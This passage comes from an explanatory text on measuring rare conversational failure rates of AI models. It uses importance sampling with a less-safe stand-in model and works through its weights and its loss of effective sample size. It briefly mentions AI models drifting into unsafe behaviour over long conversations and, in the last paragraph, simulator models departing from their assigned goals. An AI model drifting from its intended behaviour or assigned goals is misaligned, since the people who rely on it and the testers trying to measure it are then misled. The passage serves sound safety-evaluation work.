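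Suppose the chance of drifting in the two-state example is one in a million per turn instead of one in 1,000. About 8 in 100,000 conversations of 100 turns would then contain a failure, and a tester who simulated 1,000 of them would probably see none. If the tester instead used a less safe model that had a 0.02 chance of drifting per turn but otherwise behaved like the original, about 780 of the 1,000 conversations would contain a failure. Their weights would range from 0.00005 for those that drifted at the first turn to 0.00036 for those that drifted at turn 99, the last turn at which drift can lead to a failure. These weights are similar enough to give a precise estimate of the original model's failure rate.

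A real model altered to be less safe would differ from the original at every turn, and multiplying many uneven weights together can make the result useless. If uneven weights at each turn independently reduced the effective number of conversations by 10%, a million 100-turn conversations would be equivalent to about 27. Using the less safe model for only a few turns would reduce this loss, but the tester would have to know roughly where drift begins.

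The estimate also applies only to conversations with that particular simulated user. Real people may abandon a conversation that turns strange, or they may encourage the strangeness. The simulator can drift too. In their more realistic experiment, Dongre and colleagues measured language models that played customers of shops and airlines, and some of those models departed from their assigned goals. A tester using such a simulator could mistake its drift for drift in the model being tested.
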